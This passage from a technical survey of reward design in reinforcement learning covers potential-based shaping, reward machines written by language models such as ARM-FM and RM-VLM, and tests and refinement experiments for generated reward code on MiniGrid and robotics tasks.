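If the DoorKey machine has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 1 on the last transition only, "door open" is worth 1, "key held" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and "no key" is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The final state is worth 0. With these values as potentials, the shaping formula gives the following rewards.

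| Step | Shaping term | Shaping plus task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any step that leaves the agent without the key | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.081 |
| Picking up the key | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0 |
| Holding the key, door still closed | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Dropping the key | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 | −0.171 |
| Opening the door | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
| Door open, goal not reached | 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | 0 |

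Advancing to the next stage incurs no penalty, while each step spent waiting in a stage incurs a small one. Dropping the key and picking it up again incurs a total penalty of 0.171, the same as standing still with the key for two steps (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09).

The original paper uses the opposite sign, Φ = −v. In its coffee example, waiting therefore earns 0.09 or 0.1 per step, and breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, earns 0.9 or 1.0. This doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the immediate rewards misleading. Shaping still sped up Q-learning in the grid tests, possibly because the Q-values started at 2, well above the reward of 1 for a delivery. Subtracting v has the same effect, by Wiewiora's result, as starting them close to 1. Shaping did not help in the continuous tasks.

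Parac and Ardon recommend a smaller discount factor for the machine than for the learner, because one machine transition takes many steps in the environment. If the learner uses 0.99 and the potentials stay as above, the shaping reward for picking up the key is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.081, and the penalty for each step before that is only about 0.008. Policy invariance still holds, since the theorem allows any potential.

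These potentials don't help the agent find the next event, because every step without the key gets the same reward, whether the agent is walking towards the key or away from it. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out that such potentials give no signal when the events rarely happen. They use labelled recordings to learn how close each state is to triggering an event, and add this to the potential. Parac and Ardon get a similar estimate from a vision-language model. This estimate sped up early learning on some of their grid tasks, but it did not raise final success much on any task and sometimes lowered it.

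### ARM-FM, a system in which the model writes every part

Experts have often designed reward machines by hand, although earlier methods could also learn them from data or translate them from other formal languages. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had a language model write the whole machine from a description of the task:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment, and writes the stages, transitions and rewards. The prompt asks for as few stages as possible.
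2. A second copy of the model acts as a critic. It looks for missing events, unreachable stages, setbacks without a penalty, and reward amounts that invite reward hacking. The first copy then revises the machine, and the two repeat this for several rounds.
3. GPT-4o writes a Python function for each event, and a critic reviews these too.
4. GPT-4o writes a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up the blue key". A language model turns each instruction into a vector of numbers.
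5. The agent trains on the task reward plus the machine's reward. Its input is the usual observation and the vector for the current stage.

The critics evaluate the reward machine and its code without using training results. A person can replace the critic in any round, and the paper lists three groups of tasks where someone had to. In UnlockPickup, the machine didn't account for the agent dropping the key. In KeyCorridor, it had too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On the robot-arm tasks, the reward amounts led the agent to grasp the object without moving it, so a person rescaled them. DoorKey took three rounds and needed no human help.

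The researchers compared ARM-FM with the same learning algorithms without the reward machine, using three random seeds. On the grid tasks, they also compared it with a curiosity bonus for unpredictable events and with ReAct, in which a language model picks the actions itself.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Result with the machine | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, several sizes, fixed and changing layouts | DQN | Highest reward in every setting | Lower reward |
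| UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup, KeyCorridor | DQN | Near-perfect reward | No progress, including the added baselines |
| Mining a diamond in Craftium, a 3D game like Minecraft | PPO | Completed wood, stone, iron and diamond | Very little progress |
| Meta-World robot-arm tasks | SAC | Higher success on most tasks | Lower success |

No method in Wang and colleagues' experiments exceeded 0.8% on BlockedUnlockPickup. Their agents trained for 3,000 episodes, while ARM-FM's trained for up to 10 million steps with a different algorithm, so the difference in results is not evidence that reward machines are better than ordinary reward code. ARM-FM's result does show that an agent can solve the task with intermediate rewards and enough training.

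ARM-FM also had more information than the baselines. Its labelling functions read the simulator's full grid, and none of the baselines received rewards for subgoals. The results are therefore good evidence that a model-written reward machine is better than a sparse reward, but the comparison did not include a shaping term or a whole reward function written by a model.

An ablation in XLand-MiniGrid, a large collection of small grid tasks, tested the effects of the rewards and the stage descriptions separately while one agent learned up to ten tasks at once. With neither, the agent's success fell as the number of tasks grew. The stage descriptions alone helped only a little. The rewards alone helped more but left the agent without information about its current subgoal. With both, the agent still did well on ten tasks. In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third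 without further training because the new task's reward machine consisted of similar subgoals.

Open-weight models of different sizes also wrote reward machines for 1,000 XLand tasks. Larger models wrote correct machines and code more often. However, another language model judged correctness, so these scores are less reliable than tests against known solutions would be.

### Loops that pay

Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines leave the best policy unchanged if no loop of stages has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. The DoorKey machine meets the first condition. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up never collects more than the 0.2 it would get by holding on to it.

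The paper states that all its machines meet the loop condition, but the one it prints for Meta-World does not. Moving near the object adds 0.2 to the reward, grasping it adds 0.4, and letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its starting stage. The gripper is still near the object, so the agent immediately gets 0.2 again, and each round earns a net 0.2. If each event took one step, looping forever with γ = 0.99 would earn about 6.9, compared with at most 2.9 from the machine for finishing the task. In practice, the gripper needs several steps to close and open, which reduces the gain. Returning the machine to "near object" after a release would remove the loop.

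The printed machine for Craftium has a different mistake. It lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond on transitions from the first stage, but these events happen in later stages. As printed, the machine would give a reward only for wood. The agents learned the whole sequence, so the training code probably differed from the printed machine. Both mistakes are easy to find because the machines have only a few stages. A short script can add up the rewards around every loop and check that each reward belongs to an existing transition.

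### When the labelling function is wrong

A reward machine's memory makes labelling errors more serious. When an ordinary reward function gets one state wrong, it gives one wrong reward. If a labelling function wrongly labels the door as open, the DoorKey machine moves to "door open" and stays there for the rest of the episode. If false alarms occur on 2% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

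Generated code can contain this kind of error. In ARM-FM's UnlockToUnlock task, the function for entering the goal room only checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, so it is wrong for any layout with the goal room somewhere else. GPT-4o labeled this an "example check" in a code comment.

Labels are harder to get without access to the simulator. In Parac and Ardon's system, RM-VLM, a language model writes the machine and a vision-language model labels camera images. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the system keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose the DoorKey machine is certainly in "key held", the door has a 10% chance of opening on the next step, and the labeller detects an open door 95% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time. After one report of an open door, the probability of "door open" is

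(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

A second report that the door is open raises the probability to 0.98, while a report that it is closed lowers the probability to 0.11. The agent receives the change in expected total reward. If opening the door is worth 0.3, a false report that it is open first gives the agent 0.20, and the correction then subtracts 0.17.

The table shows success rates on four robot-arm tasks, averaged over five seeds.

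| Task | Labels treated as correct | Probabilities | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The vision-language model was right about whether the window was open only 59% of the time. Using probabilities made up for much of this inaccuracy because the reward machine also included physical rules, such as that a locked drawer cannot open. The probabilities could not make up for it on the second task, which depends on recognising a closed drawer and window. The method also needs some correctly labelled recordings to estimate the labeller's error rates.

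In a separate test, the language model wrote a reward machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. But the policies in the table were trained with expert-written machines and conditions, so their results do not show how well the complete automatic system would work.

Other recent systems use language models for part of the work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe two of them. In a 2025 method by Alsadat and colleagues, the language model's answers guide a separate algorithm that learns the reward machine. The other, L*LM, also needs expert demonstrations. Other systems have the language model translate instructions into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "eventually reach A and never touch B". Standard methods can convert many such formulas into reward machines.

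### Missing, unnecessary and misordered subgoals

If the machine lacks a subgoal, the agent has to go longer without a reward, as with the first machine for KeyCorridor. Without a transition for a setback such as dropping the key, the DoorKey machine would stay in "key held". The agent therefore could not earn the pickup bonus twice, but it would receive the instruction to open the door when it needed to go back for the key.

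An unnecessary subgoal can change the best policy even when the reward machine has no loops. Suppose reaching a goal 5 steps away gives a reward of 1, the machine adds a bonus of 0.3 for an optional subgoal, and the discount factor is 0.99. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. A detour that collects the bonus on step 8 and reaches the goal on step 15 gives 0.3 × 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 1.15, so the agent takes the detour even though the machine meets both of ARM-FM's conditions. Giving the bonus through potential-based shaping would prevent this.

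Potentials do not help if the machine requires something the task does not. To make a bridge in the crafting tasks, the agent needs iron and wood, in either order, and then a factory. Suppose the wood is 2 cells to the left, and the iron and the factory are both 10 cells to the right. If the agent fetches the wood first, it finishes in 14 steps. If the machine counts the wood only after the iron, the agent needs 34 steps. Shaping preserves the best policy for the machine's reward, which here is the longer route.

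The wrong order can make the task impossible. In one of Parac and Ardon's environments, objects disappear when the agent picks them up, and the conditions are true only at the moment of pickup. If the agent picks up an object before the machine has a transition for it, the machine may never advance. A condition that stays true, such as "the agent has wood", avoids this.

Toro Icarte and colleagues removed the unneeded orderings from their crafting tasks. The bridge machine then needs separate stages for having nothing, only wood, only iron, and both. If n items can be collected in any order, the machine needs a stage for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten items. As the list grows, the machine soon becomes too large for a person to check, and replay takes a lot of computation.

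### Tasks that do not split into events

A finite machine cannot count without limit or remember an arbitrarily long path. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. They add a stack, a list to which the machine adds each move on the way in and from which it removes the latest move at each step back. With four directions, a list of 20 moves has about a trillion possible values (4²⁰), far too many for a policy table. In this task, the agent needs to see only the latest entry, which has four possible values.

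Other tasks have no clear events. A humanoid robot learning to stand up improves its height and balance gradually, and any boundary between "crouching" and "standing" is arbitrary. Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition lets each stage have its own reward function instead of a single number, so a machine can include a continuous term such as an energy penalty. PRM4RL's progress function similarly combines a subtask number with a score within the subtask, but it determines the subtask from the current state alone, so it has no memory. In both cases, someone has to get the continuous part right without help from the machine's structure.

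## Testing reward code and recognising its failures

QLLM's football function ran without errors and passed a second model's review, but it misidentified which team had the ball. Better tests can catch mistakes like this, and most need far fewer resources than a training run. The table lists seven, starting with the least resource-intensive, so an engineer can stop at the first one that the code fails.

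| Test | Cost | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code on sample inputs | Seconds | Crashes, undefined variables, outputs of the wrong type |
| Score hand-made states | Minutes of an engineer's time | Misread variables, wrong signs, bonuses that never trigger |
| Score stored episodes | Seconds, once recordings exist | Rewards that rank failures above successes |
| Search for loops that pay | Seconds to minutes | Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly |
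| Add up each component | Seconds | Terms that outweigh the task reward or have no effect |
| Probe run | A fraction of a full run | Loopholes that only a learning agent finds |
| Full run that logs task success separately | Hours | Problems that appear late in training |

### Running the code

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), Sun, Liu and colleagues measured how often reward code written by GPT-4 for 12 simulated robot-arm tasks failed to run. With Text2Reward's prompt, 48% of programs failed, usually because they used undefined variables or ignored the required format. The rate was 17% for Eureka, 12% for their own system CARD, and 6% for Language to Rewards, where the model only fills in numbers. Text2Reward's developers had reported about 10% with an earlier version of GPT-4, so a rate measured with one model and prompt may not hold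 for another.

When a program fails, CARD discards it and asks for a new one, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues avoid sending back the error message because the model may change the reward's logic while fixing the error. Wang and colleagues send the error message back, for up to three attempts. Their test environment allows only a few basic Python functions, so generated code cannot import other packages.

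The sample inputs should include the last step of an episode, a distance of zero and a state where the agent holds nothing, because ordinary states may never trigger errors such as division by zero.

### Hand-made states with known answers

In Wang and colleagues' MiniGrid tasks, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent left and right. Some generated functions treated the action numbers as directions of movement. This code runs normally but rewards the wrong actions.

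An engineer can find these errors by testing the code on a few hand-written states for which the correct reward is obvious. The following tests check the potential-based DoorKey code from earlier.

```python
g = 0.99
start = State(has_key=False, door_unlocked=False)
key   = State(has_key=True,  door_unlocked=False)
door  = State(has_key=True,  door_unlocked=True)

pickup = shaping(start, key, False, g)
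drop   = shaping(key, start, False, g)

assert pickup > 0                          # picking up the key pays
assert pickup + g * drop < 1e-9            # dropping it cancels the gain
assert shaping(key, door, False, g) > 0    # opening the door pays
assert shaping(door, door, True, g) == -potential(door)  # zero at the end
```

Reward code that stores information from earlier steps needs a test on a whole sequence of steps. For example, code for a one-time pickup bonus should add the bonus for the first pickup, add nothing for a second, and add the bonus again for the first pickup in the next episode.

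A person should supply the expected answers for the tests, because a model that misunderstood a variable in the reward code may repeat the mistake in the tests. A more detailed prompt also helps. When Wang and colleagues described every action and variable in full, none of the first or final programs used an undocumented variable or an invalid action number.

### Scoring stored episodes

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that a reward function and a discount factor together rank any set of episodes that start in the same state. An engineer can therefore score recorded episodes with new reward code and check the ranking without training an agent. One of the eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is whether the reward function ranks one trajectory above another when people agree that it is better.

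The same list recommends checking how much risk a reward encourages. Suppose a reward gives 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and 0 for standing still. Without discounting, an agent maximises its expected reward by attempting any crossing with more than a 50% chance of success. If that is too risky for the real task, the penalty for lava is too small.

CARD uses stored episodes to decide whether a revised program deserves a training run:

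1. GPT-4 writes a reward program, and the system trains a policy on it.
2. The system records 100 episodes from this policy and marks each as a success or a failure.
3. GPT-4 revises the program, using the training statistics and the step-by-step rewards from the best and worst episodes.
4. The system scores the stored episodes with the revised program. The program passes if more than 80% of the successes have a higher average reward per step than the failures.
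5. If it passes, the system trains a new policy. If it fails, the system skips training and shows GPT-4 how the program misranked the episodes.

With two rounds of revision and five random seeds, CARD matched or outperformed expert-written rewards on 10 of the 12 tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Most of that reduction comes from writing one program per round instead of 16. The episode test can avoid at most one of the three training runs, because CARD needs the first to collect episodes and the last to produce a policy.

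A third revision helped on two harder tasks but made performance considerably worse on two others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model spoiled a reward that already worked, so it makes sense to keep the best earlier program.

CARD compares average reward per step because failed episodes often last longer and can collect more reward just because they are longer. But an agent maximises its total discounted reward, so this comparison can miss a serious loophole. One example is the earlier DoorKey reward, which gives 0.05 for every step with the key and 1 for the goal.

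| Episode | Steps | Total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key at step 6, reaches the goal | 18 | 1.6 | 0.089 |
| Picks up the key at step 6, then stands still | 640 | 31.7 | 0.050 |

The successful episode has the higher average, so the program would pass CARD's test. But both the undiscounted and discounted totals show that the agent will prefer to stand still. An engineer should therefore compare discounted totals as well.

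Potential-based shaping allows a stricter test, because the discounted shaping rewards in each complete episode should add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Any other total means the code has an error, such as the wrong discount factor or a non-zero potential at the end of the episode.

If there are few failed recordings, a script can make some by altering successful ones. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues reversed recordings, cut them short and reordered their parts. The vision-language reward models they tested still gave many of the altered episodes high scores. For DoorKey, a script could remove the last steps before the goal or insert ten rounds of dropping and picking up the key. The second change would also reveal a loophole that no earlier agent had found.

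### Loops and component sizes

An agent can exploit a loop if it can return to the same state with more total reward than it had before, then repeat the loop. In a reward machine, a script can check for this by adding up the rewards around every loop. For other code, an engineer can replay short cycles, such as grasping and releasing an object or approaching a target and backing away, and check whether the total reward increases.

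Wang and colleagues' example reward of 0.02 for every forward step fails this test. An agent can loop through four cells with four forward steps and four turns, collecting 0.08 per loop. Over 640 steps, it collects 6.4, while reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1.

On a small grid, a standard planning method such as value iteration can calculate the best policy for the generated reward. For example, 8×8 DoorKey with a fixed layout has fewer than 20,000 states, even counting every place where the agent could drop the key. If the best policy does not reach the goal, the reward is wrong for that layout.

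The next test adds up each component over stored episodes and compares each total with the task reward. In one of Wang and colleagues' DoorKey runs, the model's first program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for holding the key can add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

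Small or constant components also need attention. CARD prompts the language model to rescale, rewrite or remove a component whose value hardly changes during training, since the agent is not learning from it. A component much larger than the others should be scaled down. Potential-based terms can be large at individual steps without causing harm, so their discounted totals matter more than their values at any one step.

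### Probe runs and full runs

The earlier tests cover only states and episodes that someone thought to include. A probe run lets an agent look for other ways to earn the reward. Wang and colleagues train for 500 episodes on their grid tasks and check three conditions:

- If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task.
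- If both are below 0.1, the added reward may be too weak.
- If success stays between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 percentage points after more than 1,000 episodes, learning may have stalled.

The third condition could never trigger in their main grid experiments because the probes were too short.

Short probes can also mislead. In a test with three seeds per probe length, refinement on DoorKey-8×8 gave average success rates of 67%, 100% and 98% with probes of 300, 500 and 800 episodes. On KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search rooms for a key, the same probe lengths gave 49%, 40% and 100%.

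A full run should log task success, the shaped return, each reward component and how often the agent reaches each subgoal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends defining the true reward separately from any shaping. Engineers can then adjust the shaping after watching an agent, and change the true reward only to measure the task better. Without that separation, an engineer may change the objective just because the new version is easier to learn.

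### Reward refinement in 13 environments

Wang and colleagues used probe runs to study how model-written rewards fail. They tested nine grid tasks, two reaching tasks for robot arms and two running or hopping tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward code, and all agents used the learning algorithm PPO. The five conditions were:

- the environment's own reward, with no shaping
- one-shot code from a single request
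- refined code, with up to three probe runs and revisions
- a hand-made reward
- a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar states

To refine its code, the model received the previous version, the probe results, warnings from the checks and a list of common mistakes. Refinement stopped early if the probe reached 95% success. The agent then trained from scratch with the final code.

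The table shows average success over the last 100 training episodes, or average return for the last two tasks. Most results use ten seeds, but the refined results for HalfCheetah and Hopper use six.

| Environment | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-made | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
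| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 67.5% |
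| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

Refinement helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the subgoals are clear and the variables describe them well. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping. The novelty bonus had an untuned weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.01, agents solved DoorKey-5×5 but still reached only 0.9% on the larger version.

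The researchers found two common failures in the one-shot code: reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the task reward, and incorrect assumptions about the environment or its variables. Rewards that were too weak were rarer and harder to tell apart from ordinary training problems.

The DoorKey program with the 0.01 key-holding reward shows how refinement can work. Its first probe reached 29% success. The model removed that reward and added a bonus for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67% in the next probe. Larger bonuses for the key and door and more exploration rewards raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the continuous exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps. After full training, the agent succeeded in 99% of episodes.

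### Did refinement help, or only the better prompt?

The refined runs had several advantages over the one-shot runs, including more training episodes. When the one-shot agents also trained for 4,500 episodes, their success rate rose from 31.2% to 54.8% on KeyCorridor but stayed at about 58% on DoorKey-8×8. Both rates were still well below those of the refined runs. Extra training may therefore account for part of the gain from refinement on KeyCorridor, but not on DoorKey-8×8.

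The model also received a list of common mistakes, which the one-shot prompt did not include. Wang and colleagues varied the information given to the model during revision to measure the list's effect.

| Feedback | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Probe results and list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Probe results, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

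On KeyCorridor, most of the gain came from the general list. The differences between the last two rows could be chance on both tasks.

In the most careful comparison, the one-shot and refined versions had the same full description of the environment and the same advice about rewards. Each pair also started from the same program and used the same seed, so the only difference was whether the model could revise its code after a probe.

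| Model | Task | One-shot with full prompt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ten seeds are few for results this variable, so refinement may still help, but the prompt accounts for much of the large gains in the main experiment. An engineer should therefore improve the prompt first, which requires no training.

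Choosing among several programs also worked well. The best of three independent programs, selected with probe runs, reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. In another test with Haiku and the full prompt, the researchers generated two programs, kept the better one and tried two revisions without specific warnings. This method reached 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings. These differences weren't significant either.

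The KeyCorridor results need particular caution. The default refinement procedure had an average success rate of 86.7% in the main experiment, but only 35% to 71% when the researchers repeated it in other tests with three to five seeds.

### When the warnings are wrong

In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the agent tries to move quickly, and the tasks have no success condition. The environment therefore reported a success rate of zero, while returns on HalfCheetah were around 2,000. The first check treated this combination as reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

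Wang and colleagues replaced this check with one based on whether returns rise or fall during the probe. The false warnings stopped, but refinement still gave no clear benefit. On Hopper, training for 1,600 episodes without shaping gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original refinement procedure over the same total number of episodes.

False warnings may also occur on tasks with a proper success measure. Removing the reward-hacking check raised the KeyCorridor result from 71% to 100% in a three-seed test. An agent that has just learned to fetch a key, but not yet to finish the task, can have a high shaped reward and a low success rate. If the subgoal counts show that the agent is opening the door more and more often, the engineer should wait or extend the probe before changing the reward.

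### Evidence that language-based rewards can slow learning

On LavaGap and FourRooms, shaping with model-written code led to worse results than no shaping. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023), Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn found a similar problem with rewards for following written instructions. They used three rooms from the video game Montezuma's Revenge and instructions from game forums. A trained model compared the agent's behaviour with each instruction and gave a reward when they matched.

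The experiments also used simulated reward models that made known errors. One gave a reward only when the agent completed the instructions correctly and in order. Another gave half the reward for partial matches, and a third also rewarded instructions completed out of order. The learning score in the table is higher when an agent wins more often during training.

| Training | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
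|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 0% |
| PPO with correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO with RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO with RND and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO with RND and rewards for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO with RND and rewards out of order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| PPO with RND and the trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Instruction rewards appeared to help when the baseline was PPO alone, but the trained reward model seriously hurt performance when the baseline was an agent that already explored well. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier studies reported success partly because their baselines were weak.

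In one room, the agent had to fetch a key and then walk left to a door. When it could earn rewards out of order, it kept walking left without the key. A reward machine would prevent this by rewarding the last instruction only after the agent had completed the earlier ones.

The results come from one game, in which the instruction rewards sped up learning in the easiest room. The researchers describe their rewards as potential-based, but the settings limit instruction rewards to between 0 and 1. If that limit applied to the final shaping reward, the agent never received a negative reward for losing progress, and the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged did not hold.

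The 2024 follow-up by Huang and colleagues tested vision-language rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional survival game and a hard MiniGrid task. Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents with a novelty bonus alone. In a controlled comparison, false positives (rewards for behaviour that did not follow the instruction) hurt final performance more than false negatives (no reward for behaviour that did). A false positive makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, and the agent later has to return and finish the skipped step. Their new reward, BiMI, improved learning in these environments. It uses a yes-or-no signal to reduce false positives and gives less weight to noisy signals.

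*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found the same pattern in robotics. Performance dropped sharply as false positives increased, but false negatives harmed it much less. In language-model training, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an answer checker that rejected everything written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so the missing rewards only delayed it. But if a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model cannot learn that subject from the reward.

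This suggests that reward code should give bonuses only under strict conditions. If the code misses a key pickup, the agent still has the task reward, but a bonus for merely standing near the key can keep the agent there. Müller and Kudenko's tests with wrong labels showed that potential-based shaping reduces the damage from false positives.

### Symptoms and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check | Repair |
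|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped return rises while success stays flat | The agent collects a bonus repeatedly or delays finishing | See which component grows, and watch a few episodes | Remove the bonus, pay it once, or turn it into a potential |
| Learning stalls after one subgoal | The next stage has no reward, its condition never triggers, or leaving the subgoal brings a penalty | Count visits to each subgoal and test the next transition by hand | Add a term for the next stage, correct the condition, or keep the potential high after the subgoal |
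| Results vary widely by seed | Each seed used a different program, or the agent rarely finds the goal | Train one program with several seeds | If programs differ, choose or revise them. If seeds differ, train longer or improve exploration |
| Performance falls when shaping stops | The shaping changed the best policy, or the value estimates still include it | Continue training on the task reward | Fade the shaping out, or use a potential and let the values adjust |

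To find the source of variation between seeds, Wang and colleagues trained agents with five reward programs, using the same five seeds for each program, for 25 runs per task. On DoorKey-8×8, differences between programs accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. On Hopper, the estimate was 7%. Revising the program is therefore a sensible first step on DoorKey, while changes to training may help more on Hopper.

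Performance can drop after shaping stops even if the reward was good. With potential-based shaping, the agent learns Q − Φ instead of Q. If the shaping suddenly stops, the agent's estimates are wrong by Φ in every state, and performance can fall until it corrects them. Adding Φ back to the learned values avoids this. If performance stays low after much more training, the agent probably still depends on the added reward to find the goal. For systems such as ARM-FM, the engineer should also keep the reward machine's state as an input when removing the machine's rewards, since the policy depends on that state.

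### Separating credit assignment from exploration

When reward code passes every test and speeds up learning, the agent may have used its successes better or just had more of them. An experiment can separate the two by giving a learner with shaping and a learner without it the same episodes:

1. Collect a fixed set of DoorKey episodes, for example 100 successes and 400 failures. The failures help the learners distinguish useful actions from harmful ones.
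2. Make two copies of the set. One contains only the task reward, and the other also contains the shaping term.
3. Train two agents with the same starting network and algorithm, giving them the same batches in the same order.
4. Test both regularly in the environment and measure only task success. Do not add the test episodes to the training data.

If the agent with shaping learns faster, exploration cannot be the reason, because neither agent chose its training data. Repeating the test with 10, 30 and 300 successful episodes would show whether shaping helps the agent learn more from each success.

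To measure the effect of exploration as well, a researcher can collect a second set of episodes with an agent that receives shaping.

| Source of the episodes | Learner with task reward only | Learner with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without shaping | A | B |
| Agent with shaping | C | D |

The difference between A and B comes from how the learners use the data, while the difference between A and C comes from the episodes themselves. If C does almost as well as D, the shaping mainly helped to find better episodes.

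The experiment needs an algorithm that can learn from another agent's data, such as DQN. PPO is unsuitable because it relies on recent data from its own policy. The type of value update also matters because potential-based shaping helps one-step updates more than updates from whole-episode returns.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a template for testing reward code. In its tandem setup, one agent acts and learns normally, while a second learns from the same batches without choosing any actions. In another version, a partly trained agent splits into two identical copies. One stops learning but continues to collect data, and the other learns from that data. The setup was designed to study passive learning and did not compare rewards, but a researcher could give a shaping reward to one of two passive learners.

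As the paper's title suggests, passive learning is itself difficult. An agent may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the data, and it can't try the action to correct the estimate. Both learners in the proposed experiment should therefore be passive. If both fail, we can conclude little about the shaping term.

No published study of model-written reward code appears to include this full experiment. LaRe's and RUDDER's tests with delayed rewards come fairly close to it, because in tasks such as running, almost every episode has an informative return. The agents do not have to find a rare success first, so better credit assignment is a likely reason for faster learning, although each agent still collected its own data.

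Wang and colleagues' DoorKey-8×8 result is weaker evidence about credit assignment. Without shaping, agents succeeded in 2.3% of the last 100 episodes, and in only 4.7% after training for 4,500 episodes. They found the goal occasionally but did not improve much. Pignatelli and colleagues would attribute this to poor credit assignment only if the data contained enough successes. PPO discards each batch after a few updates, so it may have had too few successes to learn from.

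The results suggest that exploration mattered more than credit assignment in Montezuma. Correct instruction rewards took PPO from complete failure to success in every run. When RND already provided enough exploration, the same rewards raised the learning score only from 0.550 to 0.608, a difference that was not significant.

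## Reward code for training language-model agents

In the earlier sections, the learner was usually a small neural network, and the language model only wrote its reward. The learner can also be a language model that uses tools over many turns, for example to search an online shop and buy a product. In each turn, the model writes a response that ends in a command, and the environment returns the result.

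For a language-model agent, the state is mostly text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup for a single response, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the next state is the text so far plus that token. The reward is usually zero until the end, when a program or another model scores the result. The discount factor is commonly 1. Tool use adds a hidden part to the state, such as the contents of a database, which the agent sees only through the tool's replies.

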